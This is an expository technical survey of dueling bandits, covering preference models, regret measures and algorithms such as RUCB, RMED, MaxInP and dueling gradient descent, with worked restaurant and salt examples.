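# Optimising an unknown function from pairwise preferences: bandits over infinite domains and learning from human feedback

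## What does it mean to optimise a function seen only through comparisons?

Many practical problems require finding the best of several options when the only way to learn about an option is to try it. The standard mathematical model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, an algorithm called the learner picks one option and sees a noisy payoff. A single good result is weak evidence, so the learner has to divide its rounds between exploitation (playing the option with the best record so far) and exploration (trying others that may turn out better). Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952. The usual applications are clinical trials, web advertising and recommendation systems.

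In a preference-based bandit, or dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and finds out only which is better. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) contrasts this kind of feedback, such as "A is preferred to B", with feedback such as "A has value 2.5". The answers are also noisy, so the same comparison may get a different answer next time. As in an ordinary bandit, the learner wants the option with the highest value, but it has to maximise the function without seeing any of its values.

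Three restaurants, A, B and C, have values of 1, 0 and -1 to the customers of some town, but the learner does not know these values. An ordinary bandit that tries B might observe 0.3 on one visit and -0.4 on the next, and could average many such observations to get an estimate close to 0. A dueling bandit sends a customer to both B and C and observes only which one the customer prefers, in this case B.

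### Why give up the numbers?

Some payoffs cannot be measured directly, such as how good a meal tastes or how well a page of search results served the person who asked for it. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) describes such payoffs as having "no natural scale". Other payoffs can be measured, but the measurements may be inaccurate or systematically biased. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) lists drug testing, search engines and the tuning of language models as examples.

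Ratings are hard to compare because a rater's standards shift. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), gave the example of someone who looks at two handwriting specimens in an unusually generous mood, so that both seem better than they normally would. The mood would distort scores given on different days, but it largely cancels in a side-by-side comparison because it raises both specimens. Comparisons can also introduce bias. Thurstone noted that a very fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them but doesn't change their order.

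User behaviour is no more reliable than ratings. People click on results near the top of a page whether or not they are relevant, so a click count partly measures position. To get around this, Yue and Joachims (2009) suggest in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* that a search engine can interleave the results of two ranking methods in a single list and record which method's results get more clicks. This gives only a preference between the two methods.

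Papers in this field mostly assume that people compare options more reliably than they rate them. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), for example, states this as a fact about users of recommendation systems without supporting it. Yue and Joachims do cite experiments, but those concern interleaved search results and may not generalise to restaurants or drugs.

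### A model of noisy answers

Some assumption has to connect the unseen values with the answers. Write f for the utility function, the unknown function that gives each action x (each thing the learner can try) its value f(x). The usual assumption is that x beats x' with probability

P(x beats x') = s(f(x) - f(x')), where s(a) = 1/(1 + exp(-a)).

The function s is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. If two actions have equal utility, each wins with probability one half. As the gap in utility grows, the better action becomes more likely to win, but never certain to. In the example, f(A) = 1, f(B) = 0 and f(C) = -1, so A beats B with probability s(1) = 0.731, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability s(2) = 0.881.

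This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is older than any bandit algorithm. Thurstone wanted a scale for qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies between occasions along a bell curve, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression. How often one specimen wins then gives the distance between the two. Two years later Ernst Zermelo proposed the sigmoid version for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. In his survey *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural scale and tasters tire after a few samples. He and Terry gave each item a positive "worth" and let item i beat item j with probability worth(i) / (worth(i) + worth(j)). Setting f to the logarithm of the worth gives the formula above.

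In one of Bradley's data sets, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, but nobody compared the third variant with the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. From these the model predicts that the third variant would beat the fourth about 62% of the time, based only on how each had done against the other two. A table with a separate probability for every pair could not give a prediction for that match. The model might be wrong, so Bradley tested it against such a table on the five pairs that were compared and found no reason to doubt it.

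Other curves could replace the sigmoid. A function that turns a utility difference into a probability of winning is called a *link function*, and most of the theory needs only that it increases smoothly and treats the two sides alike, so that s(a) + s(-a) = 1. Thurstone's bell curve gives another such link. Under the simplest case of his law, winning shares of 0.731 and 0.881 put B at a distance of 0.87 from A and C at a distance of 1.67, a little less than twice as far, while the sigmoid puts C exactly twice as far. Data rarely settle a difference that small. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) argues that Bradley-Terry is the simplest model, on a measure the paper proposes, that meets a set of plausible constraints. That is a good reason to start with Bradley-Terry, but it is not evidence that people answer this way. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer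 testing, the model usually fits, and when it fails, one item often has some characteristic that the others lack.

Thurstone and Bradley analysed comparisons that an experimenter had planned and collected in advance. Yue and Joachims turned the same kind of data into a sequential problem and named it "dueling bandits". Their search engine learns from people as they use it, so a bad choice of what to compare immediately gives someone worse results. In their version, the actions fill a continuous region and the utility has a single peak. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the case of a fixed list of K options in work published in a journal in 2012.

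### What comparisons can and cannot reveal

Suppose the three restaurants were worth 101, 100 and 99 instead of 1, 0 and -1. The differences, and therefore the probabilities, would be the same, so no number of comparisons could tell the two cases apart. In general, adding a constant to f changes no answer. Pásztor and colleagues point out that this does not hinder the search, because the constant does not move the maximum. Restaurant A is the best in both cases. A learner can therefore find the best action without knowing how good it is. In practice it fixes the constant by convention, as Thurstone did by setting one specimen's value to zero and Bradley did by making the worths sum to one.

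Multiplying f changes the win probabilities. With values of 2, 0 and -2, A would beat B with probability 0.881, and the learner would eventually detect the difference. Under the sigmoid, a utility gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. This meaning comes entirely from the noise. If the better restaurant won every time, the learner could infer the order A, B, C but not the distances between them. It can infer distances only from how often the worse action wins, using the assumed link function to convert that frequency into a distance. Thurstone acknowledged this, calling his scale "at best an artificial construct". A wrong choice of link function preserves the order of the actions but may distort their spacing.

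The best action can also be defined without f. A *Condorcet winner*, a term from voting theory, is an action that beats every other action with probability at least one half. If the preferences come from a utility function f, the action x* that maximises f is a Condorcet winner, because f(x*) - f(x) is never negative and s is at least one half for non-negative inputs. Without a utility function, the preferences may form a cycle, and then there may be no Condorcet winner.

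### Two ways to keep the score

A learner that compares B with C a thousand times has learned something about B and C, and has fed a thousand customers badly. *Regret* measures that cost: how far the chosen actions fall short of the best one. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over all T rounds, and for dueling bandits it comes in two forms. If the learner compares x_t with x'_t in round t, the first form counts in winning probabilities:

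sum over t of [P(x* beats x_t) + P(x* beats x'_t) - 1] / 2.

The second counts in utilities:

sum over t of f(x*) - [f(x_t) + f(x'_t)] / 2.

Comparing B with C gives a regret of (0.731 + 0.881 - 1)/2 = 0.306 by the first measure and 1 - (0 - 1)/2 = 1.5 by the second. The values for the other pairs are below.

| Pair | Chance that the first wins | Probability regret | Utility regret |
|---|---|---|---|
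| A and A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.731 | 0.116 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 0.190 | 1.0 |
| B and B | 0.500 | 0.231 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 0.306 | 1.5 |
| C and C | 0.500 | 0.381 | 2.0 |

Yue and colleagues interpret the probability form in terms of users. If customers were offered A and either B or C, picked at random, 80.6% would choose A. The 0.306 is the excess over one half, the fraction expected if the alternative were A itself.

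The two columns do not rank the pairs identically, since A with C and B with B tie in utility but differ in probability. They do stay roughly in proportion. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so a utility gap of d can raise the winning probability above one half by at most d/4. For positive gaps the curve also bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining its values at zero and at the largest gap. In the example the largest gap is 2, and that line has slope 0.381/2 = 0.19. Every gap d therefore adds between 0.19d and 0.25d to the winning probability, and the probability regret of any sequence of comparisons is between 0.19 and 0.25 times its utility regret. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) proves a looser version for linear utilities of bounded size, with factors of 1/(4e), about 0.09, and 1/2.

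This is why authors use the two forms interchangeably and say that they agree "up to constants", but the constants depend on the range of the utilities. With gaps as large as 10, the lower factor drops to 0.05, because a winning probability cannot exceed 1 however bad the losing action is. A poor restaurant and a dangerous one therefore have almost the same probability regret, even though their utility regrets differ substantially.

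Some papers define regret differently. Yue and Joachims added the two probability gaps without halving them, which doubles every figure. *Weak regret* counts only the gap of the better of the two actions, so any pair containing A has zero weak regret. Weak regret never exceeds the average form, as Ben Yahmed and colleagues note, so a guarantee for the average also holds for weak regret.

Comparing A with itself, as in the first row of the table, incurs no regret but gives no information, since the answer is a coin toss whatever f may be. In an ordinary bandit, exploitation still produces data, because the gambler who stays with the best machine keeps seeing what it pays. In a dueling bandit, pure exploitation stops the learning. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe it as abstaining from further information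 and committing to one arm. A learner that commits too early to B versus B loses 1 in utility in every remaining round and receives no sign of its mistake. The usual standard for a good algorithm is that its cumulative regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

In some problems, only the final choice matters, as when a laboratory compares recipes before a product launch. *Simple regret* is the shortfall of the one action that the learner recommends at the end, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Comparing C with C then counts the same as comparing A with B, since each uses one comparison. The natural question is how many comparisons the learner needs to name the best action with a given confidence.

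A method for one of these goals can also serve the other. If a learner has low cumulative regret, it can recommend an action drawn at random from all those it compared, and the expected utility shortfall of that action is the cumulative regret divided by T. Conversely, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms that first search until they can identify the best action with an error probability of at most 1/T, and then compare that action with itself for the remaining rounds. Identifying the wrong action adds at most 1 per round to the probability regret, for at most T rounds, and happens with probability at most 1/T. Such errors therefore add at most 1 to the expected regret, and practically all of the regret comes from the search phase.

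### When the result is a foregone conclusion

Some comparisons reveal more than others. Thurstone warned that winning shares of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable measurements of distance and should be weighted differently. His rule gives the 0.55 about nine times the weight of the 0.99 when both come from the same number of judgments.

The reason lies in the slope of the link function. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the utility gap produces a visible change in how often the better action wins. Far out on the curve it is almost flat, and quite different gaps produce nearly the same answers. For the sigmoid, 1 divided by the slope at a gap of d is exp(d) + 2 + exp(-d), which grows very fast:

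| Utility gap | How often the worse action wins | 1 / slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 time in 3.7 | about 5 |
| 5 | 1 time in 150 | about 150 |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | about 22,000 |

The largest value of 1/slope over all pairs of actions is the constant *kappa*. For the three restaurants the widest gap is 2 and kappa is about 9.5. If utilities range from -5 to 5, the widest gap is 10, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues put kappa above 22,000. (Authors do not agree on the convention. Saha and Gopalan use the same letter for the smallest slope, so that in their formulas a small kappa is the bad case.)

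Suppose one restaurant has beaten another 1,000 times in a row. Such a run has a probability of about 0.96 if the true gap is 10, and about 0.72 if it is 8. The learner has long known which restaurant is better, but still has hardly any idea by how much. Comparisons between close pairs give the most information about the size of the gap, but the learner needs many of them to tell which option is better. The number needed grows as 1 over the square of the distance between the winning probability and one half, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 85 times as many comparisons as a gap of 1.

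The sizes of utility differences matter because a learner with many actions cannot compare every pair directly. It has to infer how A compares with C from how each did against B, which requires distances as well as an order. Kappa is the factor by which uncertainty about winning probabilities can grow when the learner converts it into uncertainty about utilities. A regret bound that carries a factor of 22,000 is of very little practical use. However, kappa describes the worst pair, and a learner approaching the best action spends most of its rounds on pairs of nearly equal utility, where 1/slope is close to 4. Recent analyses have used this to remove kappa from the leading term of their regret bounds.

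## Why are a few options, or a linear utility, well understood?

With a short list of options, a learner can do without a utility function by estimating how often each option beats each of the others and looking for the one that beats them all. For K options, these probabilities form a K by K table, the *preference matrix*, whose entry p(i, j) is the probability that option i beats option j. The diagonal entries are one half and p(j, i) = 1 - p(i, j), which leaves K(K - 1)/2 numbers to estimate. That is 3 numbers for 3 restaurants and 2,016 for 64.

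The first algorithms relied on strong assumptions about this table. Interleaved Filter, by Yue and colleagues, requires a single order from best to worst. It also requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy both conditions, but measured preferences often don't. Beat the Mean, which Yue and Joachims published in 2011, tolerates some violations of the second condition. The user has to supply a number, gamma, for the size of these violations (1 if there are none), and the regret bound grows with gamma's seventh power.

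*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014) assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Its tests used 64 functions for ranking search results. The 2013 preprint by Zoghi and colleagues reports a gamma of 11.6 for a set of 32 of these functions, which multiplies the bound for Beat the Mean by about 28 million. More than 97% of the subsets of the 64 functions had a Condorcet winner at every subset size, but a consistent order became rare as the subsets grew, because some of the functions beat each other in a cycle.

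### One algorithm, step by step

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) records w(i, j), the number of times option i has beaten option j. The number of times the two have been compared is n(i, j). In round t, the algorithm does the following.

1. For every pair it computes an optimistic winning probability, u(i, j) = w(i, j)/n(i, j) + sqrt(a ln t / n(i, j)). The first term is the share of wins so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pair meets more often and grows slowly with time. The constant a sets its size. For an option against itself, u is one half.
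2. It keeps as candidates the options whose u is at least one half against every rival. These are the options that could still be the Condorcet winner.
3. It picks a champion c from the candidates. If only one candidate is left, that option becomes the champion and the "presumed best". In later rounds with several candidates, the presumed best is champion with probability one half, and the other candidates share the rest equally. It loses this status as soon as it stops being a candidate.
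4. It picks as challenger the option d with the highest u(d, c).
5. It compares c with d and records the result.

The optimism makes it easy for an option to become champion in step 2, but hard for the champion to be compared with itself in step 4. That comparison happens only when every rival's optimistic chance of beating the champion is at most one half. The learner therefore avoids this uninformative comparison until it has good reason to stop exploring.

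Suppose that after 1,000 rounds with the three restaurants and a = 0.51, A has won 51 of 70 comparisons with B and 23 of 26 with C. The bonuses are 0.224 and 0.368, so u(B, A) = 0.271 + 0.224 = 0.496 and u(C, A) = 0.115 + 0.368 = 0.483. Both are below one half, so A is the only candidate and the algorithm compares A with itself, which incurs no regret. But the bonus keeps growing with ln t, and around round 1,300 u(B, A) is back at one half. The algorithm then compares A with B until B drops out again. Keeping B out takes roughly a ln t / 0.231² comparisons in total, where 0.231 is the amount by which A's probability of beating B exceeds one half. That is 66 comparisons by round 1,000 and 132 by round 1,000,000, so the number of rounds that incur regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

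If the algorithm had to do this for every pair, its regret would grow as K² log T. The bound in the 2013 preprint does grow that way, because that version had no "presumed best". With it, once A has been the sole candidate, A is the champion in about half of all rounds in which anything is still uncertain, and A's comparisons with the K - 1 others are enough to settle the matter. Write D(j) for the best option's winning margin over option j, that is, its winning probability minus one half, and D_max for the largest margin. The regret is then at most a constant plus

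sum over j of 2a [D(j) + 4 D_max] / D(j)² × ln T,

which is of order K log T. Zoghi and colleagues call this surprising, since the table has about K²/2 unknown entries.

In their experiments they estimated the table from simulated clicks, then drew the answers from it. Over 4.5 million rounds with 16, 32 or 64 ranking functions, RUCB's average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the best earlier method. The worst of RUCB's 100 runs was better than the best run of SAVAGE. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing in proportion to T when the experiment ended. These results do not confirm the theorem, because the experiments used a = 0.51, and for that value and 16 options the constant in the bound is larger than 10 to the power of 200. Larger values of a make the constant reasonable but lead to more exploration.

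### The fewest comparisons that can suffice

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out how much better any algorithm could do. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the table, as long as it has a Condorcet winner. Such an algorithm must compare each inferior option i with the options that beat it, often enough that

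sum over those j of n(i, j) × d(p(i, j), 1/2) is at least about ln T.

Here d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 - p) ln(2(1 - p)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how fast evidence builds up that a coin with probability p of heads is not fair. The ln T arises because the learner must keep the probability of wrongly dismissing the best option to about 1/T. On average, each comparison of i with j multiplies the likelihood that they are equally good by exp(-d), so ln T / d comparisons reduce it to 1/T.

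A comparison of i with j costs [D(i) + D(j)]/2 in regret. Choosing the cheapest opponent j for each i gives the lower bound

ln T × sum over i of the smallest value of [D(i) + D(j)] / [2 d(p(i, j), 1/2)].

The sum has K - 1 terms, rather than one for each pair, because each inferior option has to lose convincingly to only one opponent. For the three restaurants it comes to 1.62 ln T, or a regret of about 22 after a million rounds. Closer contests take much longer to settle. In a table that Komiyama and colleagues took from a search engine for scientific papers, the best of six ranking functions beats one of the others only 54% of the time, so ruling that one out takes about 4,300 comparisons over a million rounds.

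Their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), puts the observed winning shares into the same formula. For each option, it adds up the evidence from the opponents currently ahead of it, and it keeps comparing the option until this total exceeds the smallest total by about ln t. The simplest version, RMED1, usually picks the option that currently looks best as the opponent. Its regret matches the lower bound, including the constant factor, if comparing each of the other options with the best one eliminates it with the least regret. This always holds with a utility function, because the best option beats each of the others by a wider margin than any other opponent would and adds no regret of its own.

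Without a utility function, the best option may not be the opponent that eliminates another option with the least regret. Suppose option 1 beats 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. Eliminating option 2 by comparing it with 1 adds regret of 2.48 ln T. Comparing it with 4 adds 0.27 ln T, about nine times less, even though 4 is no better than 2 in terms of regret. RMED2 estimates which opponent would add the least regret and switches to it.

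### Reusing ordinary bandit algorithms

Ailon and colleagues turned the dueling problem into an ordinary bandit problem, for which good algorithms already existed. They assumed utilities between 0 and 1 and a linear link function, under which y beats x with probability [1 + f(y) - f(x)]/2. Suppose the learner draws x from a fixed distribution with average utility m. Then y wins with probability [1 + f(y) - m]/2. If the learner records a win as a payoff of 1 and a loss as 0, the expected payoff of y is f(y)/2 plus a constant, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can choose y.

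The left-hand actions have to improve as well, or half of the regret would never go away. The algorithm Doubler therefore works in epochs that double in length, starting at 2 rounds. During each epoch, it draws the left-hand action at random from those that the right-hand side played in the previous epoch. It restarts the bandit algorithm at the start of each epoch, against the new, stronger mixture. The restarts multiply the regret by a factor of order log T if the bandit algorithm has logarithmic regret, but only by a constant factor if its regret grows as a power of T. Doubler never lists the actions, so it also works for infinite sets whenever an ordinary bandit algorithm does.

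For finite sets without structure, Ailon and colleagues proposed MultiSBM, which runs K copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each possible left-hand action. The copy for the current left-hand action chooses the right-hand action, which becomes the left-hand action in the next round. Each copy therefore always compares actions against the same one. For large T, the total regret is of the same order as for a single copy, rather than K times as large, because the copies choose the best action more often as they improve. The best action is then on the left in most rounds, so one copy handles nearly all of them. A later variant in *Dueling Bandits* (2022) cut MultiSBM's regret by about half in simulations.

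In the experiments of Ailon and colleagues, a third method, Sparring, performed best. It lets two bandit algorithms play against each other. The researchers could not prove a bound for it because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing.

With a sigmoid s, the reduction gives y an expected payoff equal to the average of s(f(y) - f(x)) over the left-hand actions x. This payoff still increases with f(y), so the same action is best, but it is no longer a shifted copy of f. It is nonlinear even when f is linear, so a bandit algorithm made for linear payoffs cannot be used unchanged.

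### What goes wrong with many options

The logarithmic bounds depend on the margins. If every inferior option loses to the best by the same margin D, the regret is of order K ln T / D, which is very large when D is small. But each round adds at most D to the regret, so the total cannot exceed DT. The worst case is a margin of about sqrt(K ln T / T), where the two bounds are equal and the regret is about sqrt(KT ln T), or sqrt(KT) with better algorithms.

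No algorithm can improve on sqrt(KT) in the worst case without further assumptions. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, prove this for preferences that an adversary may change from round to round, provided the Condorcet winner stays the same. They also give an algorithm that attains sqrt(KT) against such an adversary and the logarithmic rate when the table is fixed, without being told which case applies. It builds on Versatile-DB, which Saha and Gaillard (2022) designed for two options per round, and extends the guarantee to rounds with more than two.

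With K = 100 options and T = 10,000 rounds, sqrt(KT) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. With 10,000 options it is 10,000, or 1 per round, and the average regret per round then stays constant, as it would for a learner that chose at random. A better algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the learner makes only 2T choices in T rounds. With K = T it can try each option about twice, which is too few times to tell them apart. A continuous range of options is worse still, because the learner will never try most of them.

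A table also does not record which options are similar. If a dose of 50 mg has beaten a dose of 10 mg a hundred times, the entries for 51 mg are still blank. Pásztor and colleagues give this as the reason methods for finite lists do not scale to infinite domains.

### How a linear utility connects the answers

The simplest way to connect the options is to describe each one by d numbers, its features, and to assume that the utility is a weighted sum of them:

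f(x) = theta · x = theta_1 x_1 + ... + theta_d x_d.

The weights theta are unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, x beats x' with probability s(theta · (x - x')), so for a given theta, the probability depends only on the difference between the two feature lists.

Suppose food quality and price describe a restaurant completely, and customers have the weights (1, -1). Let A = (2, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 2), so their utilities are 1, 0 and -1 as before. A and B differ only in quality, so comparing them measures the weight of quality. Comparing B with C measures the weight of price. Suppose a new restaurant D = (3, 1) opens. It differs from A exactly as A differs from B, so D should beat A with probability 0.731, and the learner can predict this before anyone has eaten there. The learner only has to estimate the two weights, however many restaurants the town has.

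The usual estimate is the maximum-likelihood one, meaning the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Let z_i be the feature difference in comparison i, and let y_i be 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. The estimate theta^ solves

sum over i of [y_i - s(theta^ · z_i)] z_i = 0,

so that predicted and observed wins balance for every feature. No formula gives the solution directly, but the likelihood has a single peak, which standard numerical methods find quickly. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, and B has won 3 of 4 with C, the estimated weights are 0.99 for quality and -1.10 for price.

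The learner estimates the second weight from four answers, and it tracks this with the matrix V, the sum of z_i z_i^T over all comparisons, which records how much data there is in each direction. The uncertainty about a difference z is proportional to its width, sqrt(z^T V^-1 z). In the example, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, so the width is 0.1 for A against B and 0.5 for B against C. For A against C, a pair the learner has never compared, the width is 0.51, nearly all of it due to price.

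Saha and Gopalan turn these widths into error bars. With probability at least 1 - delta, in every round after an initial period of random comparisons, the true weights satisfy

(theta - theta^)^T V (theta - theta^) ≤ R², with R = (kappa/2) sqrt((d/2) ln(1 + 2t/d) + ln(1/delta)).

This region is an ellipsoid around the estimate and is long in the directions that few comparisons have probed. The learner can therefore estimate every utility difference to within R times its width, for all pairs at once.

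These error bars are very cautious. With kappa = 9.5 and delta = 0.05, R is about 13 in the example, so the estimated difference between A and B, 0.99, could be off by as much as 1.3. The guarantee therefore does not establish that A is better, even after A wins 73 of 100 comparisons, although a simple test on the same 100 answers would leave almost no doubt.

### Three rules for choosing the pair

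The learner also needs a rule for using its estimate and error bars to choose what to compare next. The first such rule with a regret guarantee for large sets of options was Maximum-Informative-Pair, or MaxInP, by Saha and Gopalan, which later papers cite as Saha (2021). It discards any option that loses to some other option even under the most favourable values within the error bars. Among the remaining options, which might still be the best, it compares the two whose difference has the widest error bar, because that comparison is the most informative.

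CoLSTIM, by Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), adds random noise to the estimated utilities and selects the option with the highest result. It then selects a second option, the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the first.

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a set of weights at random, with probability proportional to how plausible they are given the data, and acts as if they were true. Drawing twice gives two options to compare. The draws differ while the weights are still uncertain, and later they mostly agree. Li and colleagues adapted the "Feel-Good" version of the method to duels. This version favours weights under which some option would have a high utility, so that the learner does not overlook a promising option whose utility it has so far underestimated.

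Later papers classify these rules differently. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) groups the method of Li and colleagues with MaxInP, as a rule that chooses the most informative pair, while Ben Yahmed and colleagues group it with CoLSTIM, as a rule that chooses a leader and then a follower. The report later covers versions of such rules for nonlinear utilities and how they perform in tests.

### Where d sqrt(T) comes from

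All three methods have regret of order d sqrt(T), ignoring logarithmic factors and kappa, and the argument is easiest to follow for MaxInP. If the error bars are correct, MaxInP never discards the best option x*. Any other surviving option x has an estimated shortfall against x* of at most R times the width of x* - x. The estimate can be off by the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most twice that. MaxInP compares the surviving pair with the largest width, so the regret of each round is at most 2R times the width of that pair.

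Each of these widths shrinks to 1/sqrt(n) after n comparisons in the same direction, and summing them over N comparisons gives about 2 sqrt(N). If d directions share T rounds equally, each gets T/d rounds, and the total is d × 2 sqrt(T/d) = 2 sqrt(dT). R contributes another factor of sqrt(d), so the product grows as d sqrt(T), which does not depend on the number of options. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, d sqrt(T) is 1,000 for any number of options, even infinitely many, whereas sqrt(KT) for a million options would be 100,000, ten times the number of rounds.

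Whether this is the best possible rate depends on the set of options. Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound of sqrt(dT), and for a finite number K of options per round they give a second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, with regret of order sqrt(dT log K). The factor sqrt(log K) grows slowly and is only about 3.7 for a million options. But to cover a d-dimensional region finely, K has to grow exponentially with d, which makes log K proportional to d and the rate d sqrt(T) again.

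For ordinary linear bandits, Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 that no algorithm can achieve regret better than d sqrt(T) on some infinite sets. Ailon and colleagues point out that any dueling algorithm can be used to solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. Lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore also hold for duels, at least under their linear link. Even at its steepest point, the sigmoid is half as steep as the linear link, which makes the answers less informative, so there is no reason to expect a faster rate from it.

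Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the regret of all three methods as kappa d sqrt(T), where the constant kappa can be very large. It comes from R. The matrix V counts every comparison equally, however predictable its result, so a safe error bar has to be wide enough for the case where every answer was as uninformative as the worst one. With utility gaps of up to 10 and five features, kappa d sqrt(T) drops below the trivial bound of 10T only after about 120 million comparisons. The large constant is due more to the proof than to the problem, and for linear utilities Ben Yahmed and colleagues have since proved a bound where kappa appears only in a lower-order term.

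### A peak in the middle

A linear utility that is not constant has its maximum only on the edge of the region, which for an interval means at one of the ends. But many things people want to optimise, such as the salt in a soup or the dose of a drug, have their best value somewhere in the middle.

Let the amount of salt x range from 0 to 5 grams, with utility f(x) = -(x - 3)². MaxInP with the single feature x starts with some random comparisons. While the sign of the weight is uncertain, it compares 0 grams with 5 grams, since that pair has the largest width. Five grams beats none with probability 0.993, so the weight is soon estimated to be positive with high confidence, which implies that more salt is better. MaxInP then discards every amount except 5 grams and compares 5 grams with itself from then on. It loses 4 in utility every round, and these comparisons give no information that could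 correct the error.

Adding a second feature, x², solves this. Expanding the square gives f(x) = 6x - x² - 9, which is linear in x and x² with weights 6 and -1, and the constant -9 drops out of every comparison. The same algorithm can now find the peak at 3 grams. This works because someone knew in advance that the utility was quadratic. A recipe with ten ingredients needs 65 features for all squares and products, and 285 if cubic terms are included, and the factor d in the regret bound grows with the number of features. A quadratic also cannot have two separate peaks, as when customers like a dish either mild or very hot. Pásztor and colleagues conclude that linear methods are of limited practical interest. Covering every plausible shape would take infinitely many features, which would make a bound of d sqrt(T) useless.

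## What must be assumed when there are infinitely many options?

Suppose every amount of salt from 0 to 5 grams has utility 0, except for one exact amount with utility 1. If that amount is chosen at random, each amount the learner tries has probability zero of being the right one. The learner therefore only compares amounts with equal utility, so each answer is equally likely to favour either amount, and the learner loses 1 in utility in every round.

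The learner needs a limit, known in advance, on how abruptly the utility can change. Continuity alone does not provide one. A continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 and fall back within a thousandth of a gram, and a learner trying amounts at random would need about 5,000 tries to hit that spike once. However many rounds the learner has, a spike can be narrow enough for it to miss. A stricter limit makes the search faster but excludes more of the utilities that people might have.

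### Following the slope

One strong assumption is that the utility is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. An example is -(x - 3)². Many papers minimise a convex cost instead, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. A concave function has no local peaks other than the highest one, so a learner that keeps moving uphill ends up at the best action. The slope also limits how much is left to gain, because f(x*) - f(x) is at most the slope at x towards x* times the distance to x*.

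Comparing two nearby actions gives some evidence of which direction increases utility. At 2 grams of salt, the utility -(x - 3)² has slope 2. The utility gap between 2.1 and 1.9 grams is 0.4, so 2.1 grams wins 59.9% of the time. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to estimate the slope. In d dimensions, its algorithm draws a random direction u of length 1 and compares x + hu with x - hu, where h is a small distance. Under the sigmoid, the estimate is (d/h)u if the first action wins and -(d/h)u if the second wins. In the salt example, h = 0.1 gives estimates of +10 or -10, with an expected value of 1.97. With h = 0.01, the estimates are +100 or -100, with an expected value of 1.9997. A smaller distance therefore makes the estimate less biased but much noisier.

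After each comparison, the algorithm takes a small step in the estimated direction. Estimates of size d/h lead to regret of order sqrt(T)/h over T rounds. The bias, together with the cost of comparing actions at a distance h from the current position, adds regret of order hT. These two terms are of the same order when h is proportional to T^(-1/4), which makes the total regret of order T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, ignoring constants.

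Yue and Joachims had already proved a rate of T^(3/4) in 2009 for the Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent algorithm. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (2019) describes how it works in a search engine. The engine draws a candidate ranking model at random from a sphere around the current model and interleaves the results of both for the next query. If the user's behaviour favours the candidate, the current model moves towards it; otherwise it stays where it is.

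The proof by Yue and Joachims requires a fixed utility that is differentiable and strictly concave. Even then, the probability of beating the current action x_t, s(f(x) - f(x_t)), is not a concave function of x, because the sigmoid s flattens out where x is much worse than x_t, so they had to work with a function that is only "almost" concave. Lu and colleagues do not need strict concavity, and their bound holds even if the utility changes every round, provided the changes do not depend on the learner's random choices. They measure regret against the best single action in hindsight. But the utility must have a bounded slope, and the learner must know the slope of the link function at zero.

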